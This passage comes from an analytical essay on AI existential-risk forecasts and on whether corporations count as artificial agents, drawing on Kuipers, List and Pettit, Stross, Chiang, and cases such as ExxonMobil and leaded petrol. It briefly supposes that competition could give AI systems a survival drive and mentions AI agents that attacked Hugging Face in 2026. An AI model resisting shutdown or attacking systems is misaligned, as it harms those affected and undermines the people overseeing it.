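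The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual participants clearly beat members of the public, but not two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The group's median did not beat the trend formula either, but it was much more accurate than a typical individual, which is a good reason to prefer the median of a large group to any one researcher's estimate.

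The institute had hoped that accuracy on these short-term questions would show whose long-term estimates to believe. It found no significant correlation between accuracy and estimates of the risk by 2100, and the most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates than the least accurate quarter. Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret, because many of the short-term questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. A forecaster who always predicts that nothing dramatic will happen would score well on such questions even if an extinction were only a few years away.

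The superforecasters' mistake about AI progress matters for their estimates of risk. In 2022 they more than quadrupled their probability of extinction when they assumed that human-level or economically transformative AI would arrive by 2070. If progress is faster than they expected, their low estimates should rise. Yet in 2026 LEAP's superforecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.4 percent, barely above the tournament's 2.13 percent, and the experts' estimate was lower than before. The panels had different members, so this doesn't prove that anyone ignored the evidence.

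AI progress has again been fast relative to forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, LEAP's members predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. The three groups' medians lay between 3 hours and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR announced a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

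LEAP's forecasts also vary a great deal. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The experts behind a median of 5 percent therefore include both people who think the danger absurd and people who expect the worst. These estimates show that concern isn't confined to a few activists. But we can't tell from them whether the true figure is nearer to half a percent or 10 percent, since nobody has shown skill at forecasting events of this kind.

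### A number for "very small"

If Kuipers meant less than one in a million, the closest match is the tournament superforecasters' estimate of a one in a million chance of extinction from AI by 2030. If he meant about one in a thousand this century, the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration would agree with him. If he meant one in a hundred, the tournament's superforecasters would agree with him about extinction, but not about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

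The typical AI researcher's estimate doesn't fit any of these readings. The tournament's AI experts estimated a 3 percent chance of extinction, LEAP's experts a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe, and the AI Impacts respondents of 2024 a 10 percent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Few people would call a 10 percent chance very small, even for a much less serious event.

Support for "very small" is harder to find for the Singularity. LEAP's median expert sees an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defines this as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at desk work for a comparable cost. If it happens, the median date is 2050. Such AI would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, but about half of AI Impacts' respondents thought progress was at least as likely as not to accelerate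 tenfold. The experts Müller and Bostrom surveyed expected superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI. Since most of the experts expect AI to reach about the human level, someone who considers a Singularity very unlikely has to explain why progress would stop near that point.

Several sceptics in the adversarial collaboration considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that governments should respond to a 1 percent chance of losing most of humanity just as they would to a 25 percent chance.

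## The argument that corporations are artificial agents

Kuipers never explained why he considered the risks of a Singularity and a robot takeover "very small". Later in the same 2012 paper he wrote that he had "rejected as implausible" a war of extermination by hostile robots, but he had not argued against one earlier in the paper. His closest thing to a reason was a bracketed remark that people design robots, so a robot may or may not have a drive to survive. The rest of the paper is about corporations, and his argument that they are intelligent agents could succeed even if he was wrong about AI.

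### How a corporation meets the definition

Suppose a supermarket chain is losing customers. Its tills record the fall in sales, which counts as perception. Its databases and reports store some knowledge, but Kuipers thinks most of a corporation's knowledge is in the minds and skills of its staff, such as a buyer's sense of which suppliers deliver on time. When a manager proposes lower prices, colleagues check the idea against the chain's goals and priorities before anyone acts on it. Kuipers regards such checks and fixed business procedures as how a corporation draws inferences. The chain can then act in its own name, for example by signing a contract or suing a supplier.

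Kuipers uses the term "corporate entities" for legal constructs that consist of other agents and can act on their own behalf. These include charities, unions, churches and governments as well as businesses.

Corporations have no natural lifespan, but they can run out of money or disappear in a merger. Kuipers argues that this kind of Darwinian selection gives them a drive to survive, because the firms that remain are the ones that accumulated wealth and protected it. The comparison with evolution is loose, because animals inherit their parents' traits quite exactly, whereas a new firm copies a successful one only roughly. Boards also often agree to sell their company to a rival at a good price for shareholders, although the sale may end its separate existence. For many firms, survival is therefore an instrumental goal of the kind Omohundro described, useful for making money but not always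 worth pursuing.

Kuipers did not notice that his argument about selection also applies to AI. If competition can give corporations a survival drive that no founder intended, competition between AI developers might give AI systems one too, since customers and companies decide which systems to keep running and copy. This weakens the one reason he gave for worrying less about robots than about corporations, though it doesn't show that AI systems will resist being switched off.

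Kuipers places corporations on a wide spectrum according to how far they are agents separate from their members. A plumber who sets up a company for her own work makes all its decisions, and nobody learns anything by treating the company as a second agent. At the other end are companies such as Microsoft and General Motors, which he considers as distinct from their most powerful members as a person is from their heart or brain. His main evidence is that Apple could dismiss its founder, Steve Jobs. He does not say where on the spectrum separate agency begins, and limits his claims to large, lasting organizations.

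Kuipers does not consider even corporations to be persons. A corporation probably isn't conscious, so it can't feel pain, fear, shame or guilt, and without those feelings it has no conscience. It also lacks imagination and depends on people to picture a product that doesn't exist yet. Corporations can split, merge and own one another, and someone who wants to hide their responsibility can set up a dummy company. Kuipers therefore prefers the term "legal agent" to "legal person".

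Corporations' lack of a conscience matters because society restrains people partly through shame. Kuipers suggests that corporations should use the moral sense of the people inside them, not override it with a goal such as "Profit above all!" If this failed, he feared that humans would be subjugated, a fate more like that of dairy cows than extinction.

### What Kuipers kept and what he changed

In *Trust and Cooperation* (2022), Kuipers still treats corporations and governments as decision-makers comparable to AI systems, but he no longer calls the risks from AI very small. He lists superintelligent AI among the potential existential threats to society, along with climate change and an oversimplified form of capitalism. He still doubts predictions of an intelligence explosion, because he thinks they pay too little attention to how scarce resources slow growth and how hard it is to predict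 systems in which small differences have large effects. He thinks the real danger is "super-power", for example if someone gives control of nuclear weapons to a system much less intelligent than a person. His argument is better than the one he made in 2012, but scarce resources do not settle the matter, because growth models differ on how soon scarcity would slow growth.

His explanation of why artificial agents cause harm changed too. In 2012 he emphasized that corporations have no conscience. In 2022 he emphasized that all agents have to use simplified models of the world, and that a model can leave out something important. He illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police question two partners in crime separately:

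| | Partner stays silent | Partner testifies |
|---|---|---|
| You stay silent | 1 year each | You 4 years, partner free |
| You testify | You go free, partner 4 years | 3 years each |

Testifying shortens your sentence whatever your partner does. Your partner is in the same position, so you both testify and serve three years instead of the one you would have served if you had both stayed silent. Kuipers thinks the mistake is to count only years in prison. If you also value being trustworthy, so that staying silent counts as a year less in prison and testifying as a year more, then silence is better whatever your partner does. He compares a firm that considers only profit to a prisoner who considers only the length of the sentence.

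Whether the solution works depends on the payoffs. In *AI and Society* (2023), Kuipers uses a version in which two cooperating partners get 3 each and someone who cheats a cooperating partner gets 5. Adding 1 for cooperation and subtracting 1 for cheating would make both choices worth 4 with a cooperating partner, so an agent would have no reason to prefer honesty. Kuipers admits that the method is not robust. It also assumes that the agent already values trust, a goal that someone has to give a corporation.

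By 2023 he was calling corporate entities "undeniably artificial". He suggested that they might be clearer examples of artificially intelligent decision-makers than the AI systems of the time, because corporations could compare several models of a complicated situation. He said trusting an AI system was "for the time being" like trusting a climbing rope, since all that mattered was whether it worked reliably. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 divided up the work and could veto one another's plans, so the contrast between a deliberating company and a simple program is much weaker than it was in 2023.

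### Three directors who cannot agree with themselves

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have tried to show that a company has beliefs distinct from those of its staff, which a textbook definition can't establish. They make the case in several works, including *Group Agency* (2011). Their argument starts from a voting problem that Pettit calls the discursive dilemma in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003). The dilemma generalizes a puzzle that Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had found in courts with several judges.

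Suppose three directors agree that their company should build a factory if, and only if, there is enough demand for its product and it can afford the loan. They vote as follows:

| | Enough demand? | Affordable loan? | Build the factory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent. But if the company adopts the majority view on every question, it holds that both conditions for the factory are met and that it should not build one. The board could follow the last column and drop the project, or follow the first two and build a factory that two of the three directors oppose. It could also keep the vote against building and reverse one of its other two judgments, but that would also overrule a majority.

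Pettit also describes a more extreme case, in which three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the equipment is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one, yet all three oppose the sacrifice. If the chair takes a vote on each condition and derives the decision from the results, the group will commit itself to a sacrifice that none of its members wants.

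It is hard to say how common such cases are. If three directors voted independently on two conditions, and each answer was as likely to be yes as no, the dilemma would arise about 9 percent of the time. For a very large board, the figure would approach 25 percent. Real directors influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide. Pettit points out that the conflict can also build up over time. A board may decide in January that demand is sufficient and in March that the loan is affordable, then find in June that its earlier decisions support a factory most directors don't want.

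List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can accept every combination of individually consistent opinions, give every member equal weight, treat every question the same way, and still guarantee complete and consistent judgments for the group.

A company that contradicts itself cannot plan, and other firms would have little reason to rely on what it says. Pettit argues that many groups therefore "collectivize reason", keeping the group's judgments consistent even when this requires overruling the majority on some question. Once a group does this, you can't tell what it will conclude about a question from what most members think about it. If the directors follow their votes on demand and the loan, the company will borrow money and hire builders based on a judgment that only Director C shares. List and Pettit conclude that such a group has attitudes of its own. They don't suppose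 that it has a collective consciousness, and they accept that everything it does depends on its members.

The dilemma doesn't prove that a group's attitudes are independent of its members. Anyone who knew all the directors' votes and the rule for combining them could work out the company's decision. Directors can also vote strategically. Director A, who opposes the factory, could pretend to doubt the demand as well. The board would then reject the claim about demand by two votes to one, and the company would officially hold a view that only Director B believes. To explain why, we would have to look at what Director A was trying to achieve. List and Pettit have shown that a company's judgments can differ from those of most of its members. That is enough to support Kuipers's claim about large firms, but the phrase "a mind of its own" suggests much more.

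### French, List and the comparison with AI

The philosopher Peter French had defended corporate agency earlier, most fully in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984). He pointed to a company's internal decision structure, meaning its arrangement of posts and its rules for what counts as a company decision. When directors vote according to those rules, the vote is both their act and the company's. If three directors merely agree on something over dinner, the company has not acted. A crowd has no such structure. French also concluded that corporations are moral persons, which Kuipers denies.

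List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compares group agents directly with AI. He gives three conditions for an agent:

1. It has states that represent how things are, which work as beliefs.
2. It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as desires or goals.
3. It can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in the light of those beliefs.

None of these conditions requires a brain or feelings, so both a company and a robot can meet them. List notes that the main example of an agent in his book with Pettit was a robot. To decide whether something meets the conditions, he draws on a test by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who counts anything as an agent if treating it as one lets us predict its behaviour usefully and in detail. A company passes if knowing its goals and information helps us predict what it will do, while a volcano fails because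 physics gives better predictions.

Many groups also fail the test. People who happen to be walking down a street don't form an agent, and List doesn't count striking workers as one either, even though they act together. He suggests that the agency of groups that pass is a special case of artificial intelligence.

List also uses the comparison to discuss responsibility. A large organization can cause harm without any individual having done enough wrong to account for it. He argues in *Group Responsibility* (2019) that we should then hold the group itself responsible. AI systems could leave a similar gap in responsibility. List proposes that regulators let autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions only if the systems can act as moral agents or someone has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his proposal, objects that the first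 requirement is too demanding for current technology. It adds that transferring liability to a group closes the gap only if we already have good reason to hold that group responsible.

### Slow AIs and unchecked capitalism

Science fiction writers brought a similar idea to a much larger audience. In December 2017, Charles Stross told a conference of computer hackers in Leipzig that artificial intelligence had arrived between 1553 and 1844, in the form of "very old, very slow" AIs called corporations. In 1844, a British law let people create a company by registering it for a fee. Previously, they had needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, Stross argues that whatever a company officially does, it must also bring in revenue or go out of business, and he compares this hidden goal to that of the paperclip maximizer. A car company can pursue it by making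 better cars, but it can also lobby for laws that favour roads over railways.

Like Kuipers, Stross relies on selection, but his figures partly contradict Kuipers's picture of potentially immortal firms that grow rich through compound interest. According to Stross, a typical company in the S&P 500 index of large American firms had a lifespan of 60 years in the 1950s and less than 20 by 2017, mainly because companies buy one another. This turnover is strong selection, but most firms don't last long enough to benefit from a century of compound interest.

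Like Kuipers, Stross held this view of corporations but dismissed the Singularity, which he compared to a religion. He saw little evidence that self-directed AI would arrive soon or that anybody wanted it. Companies now sell AI agents that work on their own for hours, so he turned out to be wrong about the demand.

In the same month, Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI system that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilization to make room for strawberry fields. Ted Chiang argues that technologists find this believable because their own companies behave that way, growing as fast as they can and trying to destroy all competitors. In his view, they fear unchecked capitalism "disguised as a superintelligent AI". He argues that the imaginary machine and the real company both lack insight, meaning the ability to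 step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. Chiang acknowledges that corporations don't operate autonomously and that the people who run them presumably have insight, but he thinks the market discourages them from using it.

In a later interview, quoted in downes.ca's *Ted Chiang*, Chiang said that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". This may explain why some billionaires find the danger easy to imagine, but it can't show that the danger is unreal. Scott Alexander replied that a fusion power plant would resemble a star, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible (Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, 2018). He also noted that people such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky raised the worry before technology billionaires took it up. As early as 1959, Good had written about machines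 that might exterminate humanity. Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was using AI to warn about capitalism. That is true of most of the essay, but Chiang also wrote that the fears don't necessarily reflect a real threat.

Alexander accepted part of the comparison. He described corporations and future superintelligences as non-human optimizers, which push the world towards a goal whether or not the result is good for people. Everyone who works at Facebook knows that people value friendships away from the screen, but the company has little incentive to act on it. Alexander expected that future superintelligences would also know what people value and have little incentive to act on it.

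Chiang also writes about capitalism as a whole, whereas Kuipers writes about corporations. A corporation has a board, records and procedures for making decisions, but capitalism has none of these. Like evolution, it has no beliefs or plans but can produce results nobody chose. Stross has the same problem when he says that the car industry makes sense only together with oil, road building and insurance. These industries may have interests in common, but they have no shared procedure for making decisions, so they aren't one agent by List's test. Someone could therefore accept everything Chiang says about markets and still deny that a single company is an agent.

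### The objection that only people act

An individualist would say that calling corporations agents is a figure of speech, because only people have beliefs, sign papers and press buttons. On this view, "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is shorthand for saying that its managers, directors or shareholders intend this, just as "the kettle wants descaling" is shorthand for saying that limescale has built up in it.

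List answers with an indispensability argument. Social scientists cannot explain how certain organizations behave without treating them as agents, and if an explanation requires a property, we have a provisional reason to believe the property is real. Physicists accept electromagnetic fields for the same reason. Economists routinely model a firm as an agent that maximizes profit, and List remarks that this model may fit a firm better than it fits any human.

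The argument is weakest in its claim that attributing beliefs and goals to corporations is "indispensable". A company may keep a thirty-day limit on refunds for decades, even after everyone who chose it has left. Saying that the company has a policy is convenient, but an individualist could explain the same behaviour by the instructions each new employee received and the penalties for ignoring them. That explanation would be much longer, but it would mention only the beliefs and goals of people.

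The same reasoning would imply that people have no beliefs or desires. Someone with complete knowledge of your brain could explain why you walked to the kitchen without mentioning that you wanted tea, but that wouldn't mean you didn't want it. Kuipers similarly says that people make up a corporation somewhat as cells make up a person. If a person can have goals even though their behavior has a more detailed explanation, such an explanation doesn't show that a company has none.

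However, employees, unlike brain cells, have careers of their own. An employee can resign, leak a document or push for a merger because it will raise his pay. In the last case, someone who treats the company as a single agent will wrongly expect it to reject a bad merger. We therefore need both levels of explanation, the whole and its parts, far more often for companies than for people. This also suggests a change to Kuipers's spectrum, because size alone doesn't make a corporation an agent. A large company whose divisions work against each other may be less of an agent than a well-run firm of fifty people. List allows for disagreement among members, but only if we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain its overall behavior.

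Another alternative explains cooperation without a group agent. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who studies how people come to share intentions. Kuipers also uses Tomasello's work, and gives the example of two hunters who agree that one will chase an antelope and the other will spear it. Each thinks about what "we" are doing, but explaining this doesn't require a third agent. This account works well for small groups whose members know the plan, but less well for a company with a hundred thousand employees, most of whom have never met and many of whom don't know or care what the company is trying to achieve. Such a company can still pursue a goal consistently, because its rules and pay coordinate their work.

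Kuipers is therefore right that some large corporations are agents in the sense AI researchers use, although he makes them sound more unified than they often are.

### Whether "machine" adds anything to "group"

If the claim is only that organized groups can act as agents, it describes something much older than computers. Stross's earliest date is 1553, but Kuipers also counts governments and churches, some of which were already over a thousand years old by then. Calling a company a slow AI is therefore informative only if it means more than that the company can act as an agent.

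The word "artificial" distinguishes corporations from groups that nobody designed, such as a circle of friends. The University of Oxford described corporations as entities "we create and shape" when it held a workshop on AI and collective agency in July 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*). Legislators decide who may form a company, what it may own and who pays its debts. Kuipers likewise says that people could in principle change the laws that define corporations, though he wonders whether they still have the power to do so. Developers and governments can similarly choose what AI systems may do.

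In Kuipers's own account, most of a corporation's knowledge is in people's heads and all of its imagination comes from them. This contradicts the stronger claim implied by "machine", that a corporation works without human judgement. If every employee of the supermarket chain left tomorrow, its databases would still hold the sales figures, but nobody would know which suppliers to trust. An organized group can also pursue a goal for decades, outlive its founders and ignore what its members value. Calling the corporations of 2012 machines therefore helped predict little about them that calling them groups didn't.

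The comparison fits better as companies automate. Stross observed that firms relied entirely on people for their first century and a half, but now keep employees only while they do the job more efficiently than software. When software replaces an employee, the company's goals and procedures can stay the same, but a person who might have objected is gone. Kuipers imagined this process ending in a financial company with no workers or even shareholders. It would still be a corporation in his sense, but no longer a group of people.

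## What the record of corporate conduct shows

If large companies are agents in Kuipers's sense, we would expect them to have goals that their members find hard to change, to try to survive, and to hurt outsiders who stand in the way of profit. Court cases, internal documents and statistics on company lifespans all bear on these predictions. But much of this evidence would look the same if companies were merely tools of the people who run them.

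### What courts have said about profit

Many people believe that American law forces directors to maximize profit, and they usually cite Dodge v. Ford, a 1919 Michigan Supreme Court decision. Henry Ford, the Ford Motor Company's majority owner, had stopped paying special dividends although the company had far more cash than it needed. He said he wanted to sell cheaper cars and employ more people. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. The court said that a business corporation is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it let Ford go ahead with his new factory, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

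The legal scholar Lynn Stout argued in 2007 that law schools should stop teaching the case. In her view, the famous sentence was a side remark in a dispute over a majority owner's mistreatment of minority shareholders, and later courts had hardly relied on it. Judges normally presume that directors act in the company's best interests, so a shareholder who objects to a pay rise or a donation has to prove otherwise. A board can defend almost any generous act by saying it will eventually benefit the company.

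Judges look harder at takeover fights, because directors who resist a buyer may be protecting their own jobs.

| Case | What the directors did | What the court held |
|---|---|---|
| Unocal (Delaware, 1985) | Fought off a hostile bid | They must show a threat to the company and a reasonable response, and may consider staff, customers, creditors and the community |
| Revlon (Delaware, 1986) | Favoured one bidder when a sale was inevitable | They must get shareholders the highest price |
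| eBay v. Newmark (Delaware, 2010) | Took three measures against a minority shareholder | Two of the three were invalid |

The eBay case is the best modern evidence for a duty to pursue profit. Craigslist, a classified advertising website, charged for very few of its ads. eBay bought 28.4 percent of it in 2004, and the founder, Craig Newmark, and his colleague James Buckmaster held the rest. *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (Chandler, 2010) recounts that eBay launched a competing site in June 2007. Newmark and Buckmaster then changed the board's election rules so that eBay could not choose a director alone, issued new shares, and adopted a "poison pill", a plan that deters a takeover by diluting the buyer's stake. They said the pill protected craigslist's culture.

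Chandler, the judge, answered that people who choose a for-profit company accept its standards, which include "acting to promote the value of the corporation for the benefit of its stockholders". He cancelled the pill and the share issue but let the election rules stand, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. Voss (2010), in *The eBay Decision*, calls the decision the first Delaware ruling on whether protecting a company's culture, apart from any benefit to shareholders, can justify a poison pill.

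But Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for more advertisements, and most stayed free. In 2015 the company bought back eBay's shares. Directors therefore can't openly reject shareholder value in a fight with a shareholder, but owners with enough votes can run a company for decades without much interest in profit. Kuipers also concludes that a company may legally consider other people's interests if its directors can justify this by long-term value to shareholders. The law does not fix profit as a company's goal the way a programmer might fix a machine's. Investors who can replace the directors exert more pressure than the law does, and how much depends on who owns the shares.

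### Apple without Jobs

Kuipers's main evidence is a dispute at Apple. In May 1985, the board sided with the chief executive, John Sculley, against Steve Jobs, who had recruited him, and took away Jobs's control of the Macintosh division. Jobs remained chairman in name and resigned in September. Kuipers accepts that this was a struggle among managers, but he thinks it was also how Apple made a decision, much as competing signals in the brain determine which nerve cell fires.

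The episode shows that Apple was not the same agent as Jobs, but not that it was separate from Sculley and the directors, who got what they wanted. Better evidence would be a company that did something none of its leaders wanted, as in Pettit's example of the three employees and the safety equipment.

Kuipers also claims that a company's internal checks do "a pretty good job" of stopping a founder or chief executive from substantially changing its priorities. Jobs's return to Apple in 1997 is a counterexample. Apple was close to bankruptcy, so its directors were willing to let him remake the company. He replaced most of the board and cancelled most of the products, and within fifteen years Apple earned most of its money from phones and tablets.

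Some founders can't be dismissed. Mark Zuckerberg owns less than a sixth of Meta, but most of his shares carry ten votes each, which gives him a majority of the votes. He renamed the company in 2021 and spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality while many investors objected. Meta has tens of thousands of employees and elaborate procedures, but in who sets its goals, it resembles the plumber's one-woman company more than Apple in 1985. A company's independence from its leader therefore depends on its voting rules as well as its size.

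### ExxonMobil's climate projections

Between 1977 and 2003, scientists at Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999, reported projections of how much burning fossil fuels would warm the planet. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared those projections with the temperatures that followed. They examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers and found 16 projections. Twelve came from models that company scientists had built or run, mostly with academic colleagues, and the other four from outside researchers.

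Ten of the 16 projections, or 63 percent, agreed with the observed warming within the margin of error. If we count each graph or table once, the figure is 10 out of 12, or 83 percent. The company's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 projections by academic and government scientists. Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, where 100 percent means a perfect match and zero means no better than assuming no warming. The company's projections averaged 67 percent, and the academic and government projections averaged 69 percent.

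Exxon's managers had seen some of this work. A 1982 briefing that circulated widely among them included a graph implying that carbon dioxide at 600 parts per million would cause 1.3°C more warming than at 450. In 2015, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said nobody really knew the difference between those two levels because "the models simply are not that good". A 1988 internal memo had recommended that the company emphasize scientific uncertainty in public. In 2000, Tillerson's predecessor, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions.

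No manager in 1982 could know that the projections would prove so accurate. But even at the low end of the scientists' own margins of error, fossil fuels would cause some warming. Two of the three authors have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies. According to a university record of the paper by Supran and colleagues, the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the research. These ties give readers reason to be careful, but anyone can compare the published graphs with the temperature record.

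ExxonMobil continued its denials until at least the early 2010s. Journalists uncovered the internal documents in 2015, and dozens of American cities, counties and states have since sued oil companies. ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public. In 2019 a New York judge rejected the state's claim that the company had deceived investors about the cost of future climate rules.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Alcohol also worked, but no company could patent it. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey (renamed Exxon in 1972) founded the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell the lead additive.

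The companies knew the lead additive was poisonous. Midgley had taken time off in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning, and in October 1924 five workers died after exposure at a Standard Oil refinery. Ethyl suspended sales the next year. A government committee examined drivers and garage workers for a few months, found no good grounds for a ban and asked for further research. Sales resumed in 1926, and for about forty years the industry paid for most of that research. Its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, maintained that the lead in ordinary people's bodies was natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead.

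Regulation then worked. American car makers fitted catalytic converters to comply with the Clean Air Act of 1970, and leaded petrol ruins these converters. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. Ethyl sued and lost. The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The amount of lead in American children's blood has fallen by more than 90 percent since the late 1970s.

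In 1926 an honest manager could still doubt that exhaust fumes were poisoning the public, but Exxon's managers had good projections of global warming from their own staff. In both cases the companies treated scientific uncertainty as a reason to continue selling. Regulators didn't have to make General Motors more ethical to get the lead out of petrol. Once its new cars needed unleaded fuel, the company had a commercial reason to want it sold.

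### Nineteen million deaths a year

Tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels cause 19 million deaths a year, 34 percent of all deaths, according to *Defining and conceptualising the commercial determinants of health* (Gilmore, Fabbri and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2023). The paper adds 1.2 million deaths from commercial practices. For Europe and Central Asia, the WHO Regional Office for Europe's *Commercial determinants of noncommunicable diseases in the WHO European Region* attributes 2.7 million deaths a year, 24.5 percent of the total, to the same four products and to hazards at work. Smoking accounts for 1.15 million of these, according to DW's *WHO says these industries kill 2.7 million a year in Europe* (2024).

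Both estimates use the Global Burden of Disease study, which compares actual deaths with the number expected if people had little or no exposure to a risk. In the simplest version, if a share p of people are exposed and their death rate from a disease is R times everyone else's, the share of deaths attributed to the exposure is:

p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1))

If a quarter of adults smoke and smokers are three times as likely as nonsmokers to die of heart disease, smoking accounts for a third (0.5/1.5) of heart-disease deaths.

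The formula measures the effect of a product, not the effect of the companies that sell it. People drank alcohol long before there were corporations, and a state monopoly, China National Tobacco, makes more than two-fifths of the world's cigarettes. The food figures are especially hard to interpret. The trade site baking.ca lists 252,187 of the European deaths under diets high in sodium, a category that would normally include salt people add at home.

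The totals also depend on which estimates researchers choose. The WHO Regional Office for Europe notes that another WHO estimate of alcohol deaths in the region is more than twice the one it used. Gilmore and colleagues reach 33 million deaths worldwide by adding higher figures for each product, including 11 million for unhealthy diets. But a smoker who also eats badly may be counted in two of these figures, and some diets count as unhealthy only because they contain too little fruit. The figure of 19 million is more reasonable as an estimate of the damage these products do, but it doesn't measure how many people would live longer if corporations did not exist.

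Such an estimate would also have to count the lives that companies save. Researchers at Imperial College London calculated in 2022 that Covid-19 vaccines had prevented about 19.8 million deaths in their first year of use. Drug companies developed and made most of those vaccines, with a great deal of public money. Fossil fuels have also heated homes and powered hospitals. Gilmore and colleagues acknowledge that firms can improve health, but set out to explain the harm. In *Commercial determinants of health; accentuating positive, curtailing negative impacts* (2026), Jankhotkaew, Kosinska and colleagues invite research on both the benefits and the harms.

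Researchers don't choose their cases at random either. Supran and colleagues studied ExxonMobil partly because it had left the largest public collection of projections and had been active in challenging climate science. The case shows that a company can understand a danger and deny it in public, but it doesn't show how often companies do so. Measuring that would require picking companies without knowing their reputations and then looking for hidden evidence of harm. Within the fossil fuel industry, at least, ExxonMobil was not an exception, since Shell, Total and the industry's American trade association also knew about the danger decades ago.

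### How much political power companies have

Kuipers wonders whether people can still change the laws on corporations, citing Citizens United, the 2010 US Supreme Court decision that allowed companies to spend freely on political speech. Kuipers also says that companies such as Exxon negotiate with most countries from an equal or stronger position. The WHO Regional Office for Europe describes campaigns by tobacco, food and drug companies to block, weaken or delay health rules, including limits on electronic cigarettes in Georgia. It also reports that governments in the region carry out fewer than half of the measures WHO considers "best buys" against chronic disease.

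Lobbying is probably one reason for that, but governments also avoid taxes on drink and tobacco because voters dislike them. And companies often lose. Philip Morris lost international claims against Australia and Uruguay over their rules on cigarette packets. Ethyl could not stop the United States from removing lead from petrol, but by then it had sold the additive for half a century, so a company that eventually loses may still delay a law long enough to do great damage. These cases support Kuipers's claim that companies fight laws that threaten them, but not the idea that people have lost the power to pass such laws.

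### How long companies live

Kuipers calls corporations "potentially immortal". *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) measured how long they last, using sales reports from more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. About half disappeared within 10.5 years. Other methods gave half-lives between 7 and 12 years, but the shortest estimate left out companies still alive at the end of the period.

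The risk of disappearing was roughly the same at every age. If it is λ per year, the share of companies left after t years is:

S(t) = e^(−λt)

The half-life is then 0.69/λ. With a half-life of ten years, a quarter of companies remain after twenty years and about 3 percent after fifty. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if λ is 0.1, about 4,500 out of 100 million companies would reach the age of 100, and none would reach 200. Some firms in Japan and Europe are much older than 200, so the formula probably fails for the longest-lived companies. The Japanese builder Kongo Gumi operated from 578 until it went into liquidation in 2006.

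"Death" in this study means only that a company stopped reporting sales. Bankruptcy and liquidation together caused 8 percent of these deaths, while mergers and acquisitions caused 45 percent. Mobil, for example, disappeared as a separate company in 1999, but ExxonMobil kept its refineries and most of its staff. A "birth" is the year a company first appears in the database, not the year it was founded.

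Even so, the results count against Kuipers's claim that competition gives companies a survival drive. If competition removed the companies that were bad at surviving, those that had lasted thirty years should be less likely to disappear than those that had lasted five, but the study found no such difference. The large number of mergers is also consistent with boards being willing to sell at a good price. A few large companies, including Exxon, do last long enough to accumulate great wealth, but they are exceptions.

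### Whether executives' incentives are enough

Someone who doubts that companies are agents could explain ExxonMobil's conduct by what its chief executives, Raymond and Tillerson, stood to gain, without supposing that the company itself wanted anything. American chief executives receive much of their pay in shares. One who plays down climate change may protect the share price while he is in charge, and most of the damage will come after he retires.

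The two explanations often predict the same behaviour. ExxonMobil kept stressing uncertainty after Tillerson replaced Raymond, as we would expect if the goal belonged to the company. But Tillerson had much the same incentives as Raymond, and a board that likes the company's strategy will usually choose a successor who supports it.

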